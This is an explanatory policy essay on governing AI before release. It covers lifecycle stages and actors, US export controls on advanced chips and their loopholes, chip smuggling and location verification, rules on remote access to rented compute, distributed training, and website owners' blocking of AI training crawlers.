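# Governing AI before deployment: where rules can act on data, computing power, networks and unreleased models

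## The parts of an AI system and the stages before release

AI governance covers the laws, standards, contracts and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of its rules take effect at deployment, when a company makes a system available to customers or the public. Making a model available for the first time is usually called release. By then the company has bought or rented chips, collected data, trained a model, tested it and often used it internally. A government, a court or another company can act on each of those steps. Nuclear regulators routinely act this early, licensing a plant before it produces any power. Early action on AI is inconsistent, and identifying where it could apply requires knowing the parts of an AI system and who holds them.

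### From an answer back to its causes

A person asks a chatbot on her phone how to get red wine out of a carpet. The interface, meaning the app and the software around it, adds instructions from the company and sends the text over the internet to a data centre, a building full of computers. Chips there run the model, a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what the function does. The software breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The network carries the answer back to the phone.

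A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without further involvement from the company. Some developers post the file for the public to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

A training run uses data to set the model's weights, which start out random. The software takes a passage of text, calculates the probability *p* that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and scores the error as −ln *p*. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The software then uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂L/∂*w*, where L is the error and η is a small step size. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this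 over trillions of tokens of broad data. Fine-tuning then adapts the model, for instance with good answers that people have written or with tasks that software can score.

Much of the data comes from the web, where programs called crawlers automatically visit pages and copy what they find. Developers also license archives and pay people to write and label examples. Some train their models on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation.

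Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Training such a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running it takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so generating a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, not counting the compute used to read the question. Training the model takes as much compute as generating about sixty billion such answers.

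Making a frontier model, one at or near the highest current capability, takes thousands of specialised chips, while running a finished model takes far fewer. CeSIA's *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, stresses that nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a dataset or an algorithm. Someone who controls large clusters of chips can therefore prevent a model from being made much more easily than they can prevent people from using one that already exists.

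### Stages and actors

In this vocabulary, the AI lifecycle runs from gathering inputs through training, testing, internal deployment, release and use by others to withdrawal. Testing means finding out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Internal deployment means the developer uses the model for its own real work without offering it to outsiders. Upstream means closer to the inputs, and downstream means closer to the users. A point of intervention is any stage or component where someone can observe, permit, change or stop what is happening.

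These stages overlap more than the list suggests. Developers test a model while they are still training it, employees may use it for months before the public hears of it, and fine-tuning often continues after release. A developer can fully withdraw a model only if it has kept the weights to itself, because it can quickly shut down its own chatbot but cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded.

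In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort the field's actors into seven groups, from chip makers to end users. The table gives some of their examples, with one measure that lawmakers or researchers have aimed at each group.

| Group | What it contributes | Examples | A measure aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Processors | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC | Export controls |
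| Cloud compute providers | Computing power for rent | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Checks on customers' identity |
| Data suppliers | Text, images, labels | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Scale AI, Mercor | Consent before collecting biometric data |
| Model developers | Weights | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI | Public reports on testing |
| Application deployers | The product people use | HireVue (hiring), Character.ai (chatbots) | Lawsuits over defective products |
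| Complementary and enabling platforms | Sales, labour and distribution | Amazon's marketplace, TaskRabbit, Meta's social networks | Identity checks on buyers of sensitive goods |
| End users | The use itself | Businesses, public agencies, individuals | Human sign-off on loan decisions |

One company can fill several of these roles. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Google, which rents out computing power through Google Cloud, supplies data through YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and deploys them in its Gemini app. They also list Google among the main chip designers, which makes five roles. This overlap matters for any rule that relies on one group to watch another. For example, requiring cloud providers to report large customers puts a second company in a position to notice a training run, unless the developer is its own cloud provider.

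The seven groups leave out network operators, although data reaches developers and answers reach users only through their networks. Milton Mueller's four-part model of the digital ecosystem includes networks, along with devices, data and software. The omission has some practical importance because a company that carries traffic for many websites can recognise a crawler and block it before it copies pages that could later be used for training.

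### Why law has gathered at deployment

Part of the reason is that AI rules draw on product law, which developed around sales. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law from 1965, places liability for a dangerously defective product on the person who sells it, so it doesn't cover a prototype that is never sold. Similarly, most of the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes on AI systems begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service.

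American agencies divide their work by use. The Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees cars, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission polices discrimination in hiring. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that such agencies can often apply their existing powers to AI products without a new statute. Because a deployer works in a known setting, a regulator can set a maximum error rate for a task such as medical diagnosis and check real results against it. That rate would be hard to set for a general-purpose model halfway through training, when nobody yet knows whether it will be used for diagnosis.

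Courts usually can't act until someone has been injured. A mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, claiming that the product was defective, and that kind of suit requires a product and a user. Data collection is the main exception among the early stages, because people can have a grievance as soon as a company copies their faces or their writing. The facial recognition company Clearview AI scraped billions of images from sites such as Facebook. A lawsuit alleging violations of Illinois's biometric privacy law and other states' privacy laws ended in a $50 million settlement.

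The stages also differ in how easily outsiders can observe them. In discussing enforcement, Curl and Rozenshtein contrast requirements that are easy to check, such as whether a shipment of chips crossed a border, with ones that are hard to check, such as whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises. Their examples, in lifecycle order, show that outsiders can see most at the beginning and end. Chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, and some of the data centres that house them are visible from satellites. Finished products are publicly available, and customers, journalists and competitors all notice their release. Training, testing and internal use happen in between, inside the company, where outsiders depend on reports, audits and whistleblowers, and the law on internal use also has gaps.

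This explains why cases are easiest to bring after release, but the stage at which harm can be prevented with the least effort is a separate and more contested question.

### How far the documents lean towards deployment

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The current findings are based on a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026. The researchers chose the model in a pilot that, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents.

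*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three scoring levels for risks and economic sectors. A document scores 1 if it does not mention the item, 2 if it gives it no more than a few sentences, and 3 if it describes explicit measures, typically over several sentences or a paragraph. The project takes its six lifecycle stages from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building the model, verifying and validating it, deploying it, and operating and monitoring it.

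The documents mention risks most often in connection with deploying and operating a system, and less often with collecting and processing data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls this a "post-hoc framing" and recommends more attention to the data stage. It does not give the size of the gap, and data collection is the only early stage it singles out as lagging, so the finding does not show whether lawmakers neglect model building and testing or cover them well. Five kinds of risk do appear at all six stages: security weaknesses and attacks, poor capability or robustness, failures of governance itself, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency.

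The main limitation of this finding is the sample. AGORA collects documents that address AI directly, and Hung and colleagues note that it typically excludes general laws with consequences for AI. But general laws, such as copyright law and privacy statutes like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, govern much of data collection, so some of the apparent neglect of data may come from what AGORA excludes. The documents are also mostly American, mostly federal and in English, and they include proposals that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also found that the language model tends to record coverage when a document merely contains governance-sounding language. A fuller validation of the method is under way.

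Coverage is a limited measure because a sentence of concern about training data and a detailed duty to audit that data both count as "mentions". In a related analysis of 684 US federal documents, Hung and colleagues found that for nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it reach the top score. The OECD's stages also have no separate category for chips or internal deployment, so an export control or a rule on unreleased models has to be classified under another heading or left out.

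A rule can also be triggered at one stage and govern conduct at another. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) examines three prominent frameworks and finds that none lines up with the stages of development. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is organized by function, the EU AI Act by levels of risk and the roles of companies, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 by a management cycle. The paper therefore files each provision under the stage where the regulated activity takes place, which puts Article 10 of the AI Act, on the quality and governance of data, at the first layer of the lifecycle. But Article 10 binds providers of high-risk systems, whose duties mostly depend on a sale or a first use. A company must therefore have prepared its data properly long before it reaches that point, but may never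 have to answer for the data if it doesn't get that far.

The mapping is decent evidence that American policy documents treat AI mainly as something already in use. It provides little evidence of how much law reaches the earlier stages. Finding that out requires looking at particular rules and what they make people do.

### Reveal, permit, change, stop

An intervention can do four different things, and arguments about "regulating AI early" often run them together.

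A rule that applies before release can require disclosure while letting the builder carry on. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and capacity. A rule can also require approval before work begins. Some researchers have proposed licences for training runs above a certain amount of compute, and cloud providers would refuse to host unlicensed runs. Other rules change what a developer makes, for instance by requiring it to leave certain material out of the training data or to build a watermark into a model's outputs. A rule can also stop the work. Curl and Rozenshtein compare a cloud provider that cuts off a customer to a bank that freezes an account, and they note that the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete whole models after egregious misuse of data.

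The four depend on each other. A cloud provider that does not know who its customers are cannot tell which one to cut off, so the power to stop requires earlier disclosure. A licensing office that never refuses an application does little more than collect information. The usefulness of all four also varies with timing. An order to halt a training run delays the developer, but a developer that has saved the weights so far can resume once the order lifts. After an open-weight release, the same order does not affect copies already downloaded.

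Organizations outside government also have these powers. A newspaper can block a crawler from collecting data from its own site, and a cloud company can make customers identify themselves as a condition of service before any law requires it to.

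## US controls on advanced chips and on renting them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement applies earlier than almost any other rule on AI, before a developer has a data centre to train in. But export control law is designed for goods that cross borders, and it fits AI imperfectly because developers can rent computing power without moving a chip.

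### Why chips are easier to control than data or code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, names four properties that set computing power apart from data and algorithms, including excludability, quantifiability and detectability. Chips are excludable because nobody can copy one, so a supplier can keep them from a buyer by refusing to sell. They are quantifiable because an official who knows how many chips a company has, and how fast each one runs, can work out the most computing it could do for training in a year, in the same unit that legal compute thresholds use. Large clusters are detectable because they put thousands of chips in one place and need a great deal of electricity. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts.

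The remaining property is that supply is concentrated in a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips that other companies design. It earned about 70% of world revenue from that business in 2025 and makes nearly all the leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and more than half comes from SK Hynix. By most estimates, Nvidia had 80 to 90% of AI chip sales in 2025 but nearer 60% of the world's AI computing power, since Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres.

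The concentration of chip production also extends the reach of US law. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls cover many chips made abroad in factories that use American technology, as TSMC's do.

Sastry and colleagues list several ways compute controls can fail. Better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

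### The 2022 rule and the chips that fitted under it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on commercial goods with military uses. Its rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met both of two tests.

One test measured processing by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits (binary digits) of the numbers it works on. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the product is roughly the same whichever speed the maker advertises. BIS now calls this product total processing performance, or TPP. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992.

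The other test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Developers split the work of training a large model over thousands of processors, which must share their results at every step and sit idle until the data arrives. Moving 10 gigabytes takes about 17 milliseconds at 600 gigabytes per second and 25 milliseconds at 400 gigabytes per second.

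A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the links and leaving the processor unchanged. It sold the A800 in China with the A100's full processing speed and links of 400 gigabytes per second. It then did the same with the much faster H100, selling it as the H800, which needed no licence although its TPP was more than three times the limit.

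DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its December 2024 technical report puts the total at 2.788 million chip-hours. V3 uses about 37 billion weights on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The engineers worked around the link limit by reserving part of each processor for managing traffic between chips and by arranging the work so that calculation continued while data moved. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole, but much weaker evidence about the stricter rules that followed, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until late 2023.

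### The 2023 revision

BIS dropped the link test in October 2023. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, which covered both the A800 and the H800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) reached 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips. Exporters also had to notify BIS before shipping chips that fell below these limits but had a TPP of at least 2,400, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

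Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. The H20 is weak for training, but it reads from memory faster than the H100 does, which TPP doesn't measure. Memory speed matters a good deal when a chip is running a finished model, because it has to fetch the weights repeatedly.

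| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | For China under the 2022 rule | For China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |
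| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Licence, easier to get since January 2026 |

The revision also required a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Dubai to have a licence, just as its parent did. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026 because the withdrawal of a later rule had left the point unclear, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). D:5 is the official label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. When it issued the revision, BIS also added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to its list of restricted parties. Factories then needed a licence to send these companies the chips they had ordered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

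### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system that treated countries differently according to their tier. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set out the rule, would have controlled hardware and also the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

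US policy on particular chips changed direction more than once. The government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. Three months later, it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 to China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is over six times the H20's.

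BIS put the H200 decision into law in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applications for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not qualify because its B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The rule also limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to users in the United States, and requires the Chinese recipient to check its customers' identities to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.

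On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. A case-by-case policy gives an agency wide discretion, so the policy's effect can change with its leaders' priorities even if the text stays the same.

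Congress has since moved to take away some of that discretion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Leaders of both chambers agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

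### Smuggling and checks on where a chip is

Licence requirements don't stop people who export chips without applying for a licence. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects the lack of a public count of where chips go after the first sale, though chips may be countable in principle. The international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues suggest does not exist.

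Prosecutions give firmer but partial evidence. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet summarising American coverage. A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company that bought chips from Nvidia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of deals worth $12 billion between the two companies and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. No court has established that they did.

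One remedy is to make the chip help prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

Here *t* is the total delay, *p* is the time the chip needs to sign, *v* is the signal's speed, and dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip whose owner has declared that it is across the strait in Malaysia. The reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, including 1 for signing, which leaves 2 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so the chip is within roughly 400 kilometres. Even at light's speed in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 600 kilometres. Shenzhen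 is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to travel there and back.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be. Inspectors therefore need servers close to the places where chips are supposed to be. The method also depends on the key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted it from the chip could leave a small device in Malaysia to reply in the chip's place.

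The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some such check on exported chips. Possible methods include facility inspections, written assurances from companies and location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods differ greatly in strength. A written assurance is easy to give and would not stop anyone willing to lie on a customs form. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who can predict a visit has time to move the chips. Nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice for this reason.

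In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's own representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. According to Sputnik's report, the three security companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology and would profit from the bill.

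The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text agreed by negotiators from both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, lists the Act as one of three chip bills in the package. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote that same week. The March version of the Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require tracking. If the final text keeps that period, tracking could become compulsory as late as the end of 2027. Chips already abroad may be hard to bring into the system.

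### Renting

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but it can't show who is using it. For years, a company in Shanghai barred from buying H100s, even through a subsidiary, could rent them from a data centre abroad and train a model over the internet.

The gap came from what counted as an export under the law. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed that position in 2014. In cloud computing, the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results. This reading was reasonable when the typical cloud customer wanted to host a website.

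Early US efforts to regulate chip rental focused on collecting information from cloud companies. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The order was aimed at hackers who rented servers to launch attacks. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department combined the two requirements in a proposed rule in January 2024. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses the customer connected from. They would also have had to identify the account's ultimate owner and tell the government when they learned that a customer was training such a model.

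A separate proposal in September 2024 covered American developers and the owners of very large clusters. It would have required companies planning training runs above 10²⁶ operations to report every quarter on their plans, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

The identity checks and the reports on AI training were both still proposals when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports. The identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order, which he left in place, so the Commerce Department could still finalize them. Even then, the rule would have covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so a Malaysian company that had bought its chips outright and rented them to a customer in Shanghai would not have had to report anything.

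In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 export control law to remote use of controlled chips. A BIS regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November that year and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. According to BIS's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the regulation. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

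The new rule regulates foreign data centres through the chips they use. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the sale, even two years later, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. Chipmakers and data centres must investigate who ultimately owns their customers. Data centres that already provide a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see next.

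It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporters file reports.

"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 of them. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so a tenant with 758 H800s could repeat it in about 3,680 hours, or five months. A tenant under the threshold could therefore train a strong model of late 2024, but a frontier run, which needs vastly more compute, would be impractically slow.

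The rule relies heavily on what data centre operators know about their tenants. A shell company with an owner of record in a third country looks like any other customer, and the exemption for recommender systems depends on what software a tenant runs, which many cloud providers avoid inspecting. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable, so the treatment of deals from before November 2026 may be disputed.

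### Training spread over many sites

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If BIS counted each building separately, an operator could stay under the limit by putting 700 chips in each of ten buildings.

Technical work has made such splitting more practical by reducing how often the processors have to exchange results. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave each of eight groups of processors its own copy of a model. Each group trained its copy alone for 500 steps, then the groups averaged their changes and started again from the result. On a language task, the method performed about as well as constant exchange, with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train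 INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The computers came from about thirty providers on three continents.

That run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/55 of what DeepSeek-V3 used. It shows that the technique works at a modest scale, but not how well it would work for the largest models. Each site must also hold a full copy of the model, which becomes expensive as models grow.

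Spreading a training run across many sites weakens some controls much more than others. It makes the run harder to spot from power use or satellite pictures. It also makes any definition of a linked data centre harder to apply, because sites that exchange a file every few hours hardly look like a single facility. But it does not reduce the number of chips the run requires, so a limit on how many chips enter a country is just as effective whether they end up in one building or fifty.

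### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they pushed China to make its own chips. He put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 50%, down from 95% four years earlier. Nvidia's lost sales fund its competitors' research, and programmers who once wrote only for Nvidia's chips learn to write for Huawei's. Huang had a commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. In July 2026, China's government denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

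Defenders of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and set targets for domestic production in its 2015 industrial plan. They argue that demand for domestic chips would have grown anyway, and that a lack of equipment limits Chinese chipmakers. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, makes its most advanced chips with older machines that need more steps and produce more defective chips. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

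In September 2025, Huawei announced the Ascend 950, a chip planned for 2026 that would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. By BIS's measure, that is a TPP of 8,000, about half the H200's. The Ascend 950's successor, due at the end of 2027, would double that figure and roughly match the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. Huawei partly makes up for the lower performance of each chip by linking hundreds of them into one machine, which uses a lot of electricity.

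Attempts to train models on Chinese chips have had mixed results. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. In January 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu, announced that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no reason to make American policy look effective, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and money never had been. Chinese models have still kept improving, helped by better algorithms, smuggled and rented chips, and probably distillation from American models, so it is very hard to isolate the controls' effect on their quality.

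Part of the disagreement comes from treating controls on chips and controls on the machines that make them as the same thing. Refusing to sell China finished chips increases its demand for domestic ones, but its factories can meet less of that demand if they can't buy the machines. A government that restricted only chips would give Huawei a protected market, which is more or less what Huang complained of. The US has restricted both since 2022, and the Match Act, the third chip bill in the defence package, concerns the machines. The chip industry does not reject controls outright. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called them an important tool of national security in its April 2025 comments on the AI Diffusion Rule.

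The H200 decision partly tests Huang's argument that selling American chips in China would hold back Chinese ones. The argument depends on Chinese companies buying American chips in quantity, and six months after Washington allowed the sales, hardly any H200s had arrived. American licensing may explain some of this, but Chinese regulators had already told large technology companies in 2025 to avoid the weaker H20, which suggests that Beijing will protect its own chipmakers whatever Washington permits. If so, relaxing the chip controls would slow Huawei less than Huang hoped, while still giving Chinese developers any H200s their government lets in.

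## Blocking web crawlers and the copying of model outputs

Even a developer with enough chips needs data, and most of that data reaches it over a network. Some of it is web pages that crawlers copy, and some is answers copied from another company's model. In both cases, a company that handles the traffic can block it before anyone trains on the data, without waiting for a law. But the company has to recognise the traffic first, and a collector who expects to be blocked will try to look like an ordinary visitor.

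### Robots.txt is a request

Since 1994, website owners have set out rules for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. A compliant crawler fetches this file first and follows the lines addressed to it. A site owner can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from every page by writing `User-agent: GPTBot` followed by `Disallow: /`. A user agent is the name a program gives when it requests a page. Owners can also use the file to ask crawlers to skip particular folders or pause between visits. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, made the format an official standard in 2022.

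A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler from downloading a site's pages, because the crawler can ignore the file. The site owner also has to know the name of each unwanted crawler, and new ones keep appearing.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how well bots comply with robots.txt. They posted four versions of the file on one busy university website for two weeks each, ranging from almost no restrictions to a ban on nearly all bots. The strictest version permitted banned bots to fetch only robots.txt itself, so the researchers used the server's logs to score each bot's compliance as the share of its requests that went to that file. A partial ban also permitted bots to fetch one folder.

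| Crawler | Operator | Promises to obey? | Requests that complied with the partial ban | Requests that complied with the total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |
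| Headless Chrome | Various, mostly anonymous | Unknown | 28% | 1% |

When robots.txt banned all crawling, crawlers that gather AI training data complied in 77% of their requests, compared with roughly a quarter for bots of all kinds. Headless browsers, which are ordinary browsers that a program runs without a screen, complied least. Of the 47 bots tested under this ban, 15 never checked the file.

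These scores are based on the names crawlers declare, which anyone can fake. Kim and colleagues found signs that some of the traffic that broke the rules came from impostors. The bans covered only one site and, at the university's request, exempted eight bots, including Google's and Microsoft's search crawlers. The study is therefore good evidence that several large American developers' declared crawlers obey a clear refusal, but it provides little evidence about what else those companies use to collect data.

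*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a November 2026 figure from the company ScalePost, based on more than 50 publishers' sites. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% of them, or about 1.5 million, were for robots.txt. A crawler that checked 50 sites once a day for a month would need just 1,500 such requests, so we would expect a low percentage even from crawlers that obey the file.

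### Refusing and charging at the network

Traffic to many websites passes first through a company such as Cloudflare, which filters out attacks and keeps copies of pages close to readers. Cloudflare handles about 20% of the web, according to the Columbia Journalism Review in *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Such a company can block a crawler by returning an error message instead of the page.

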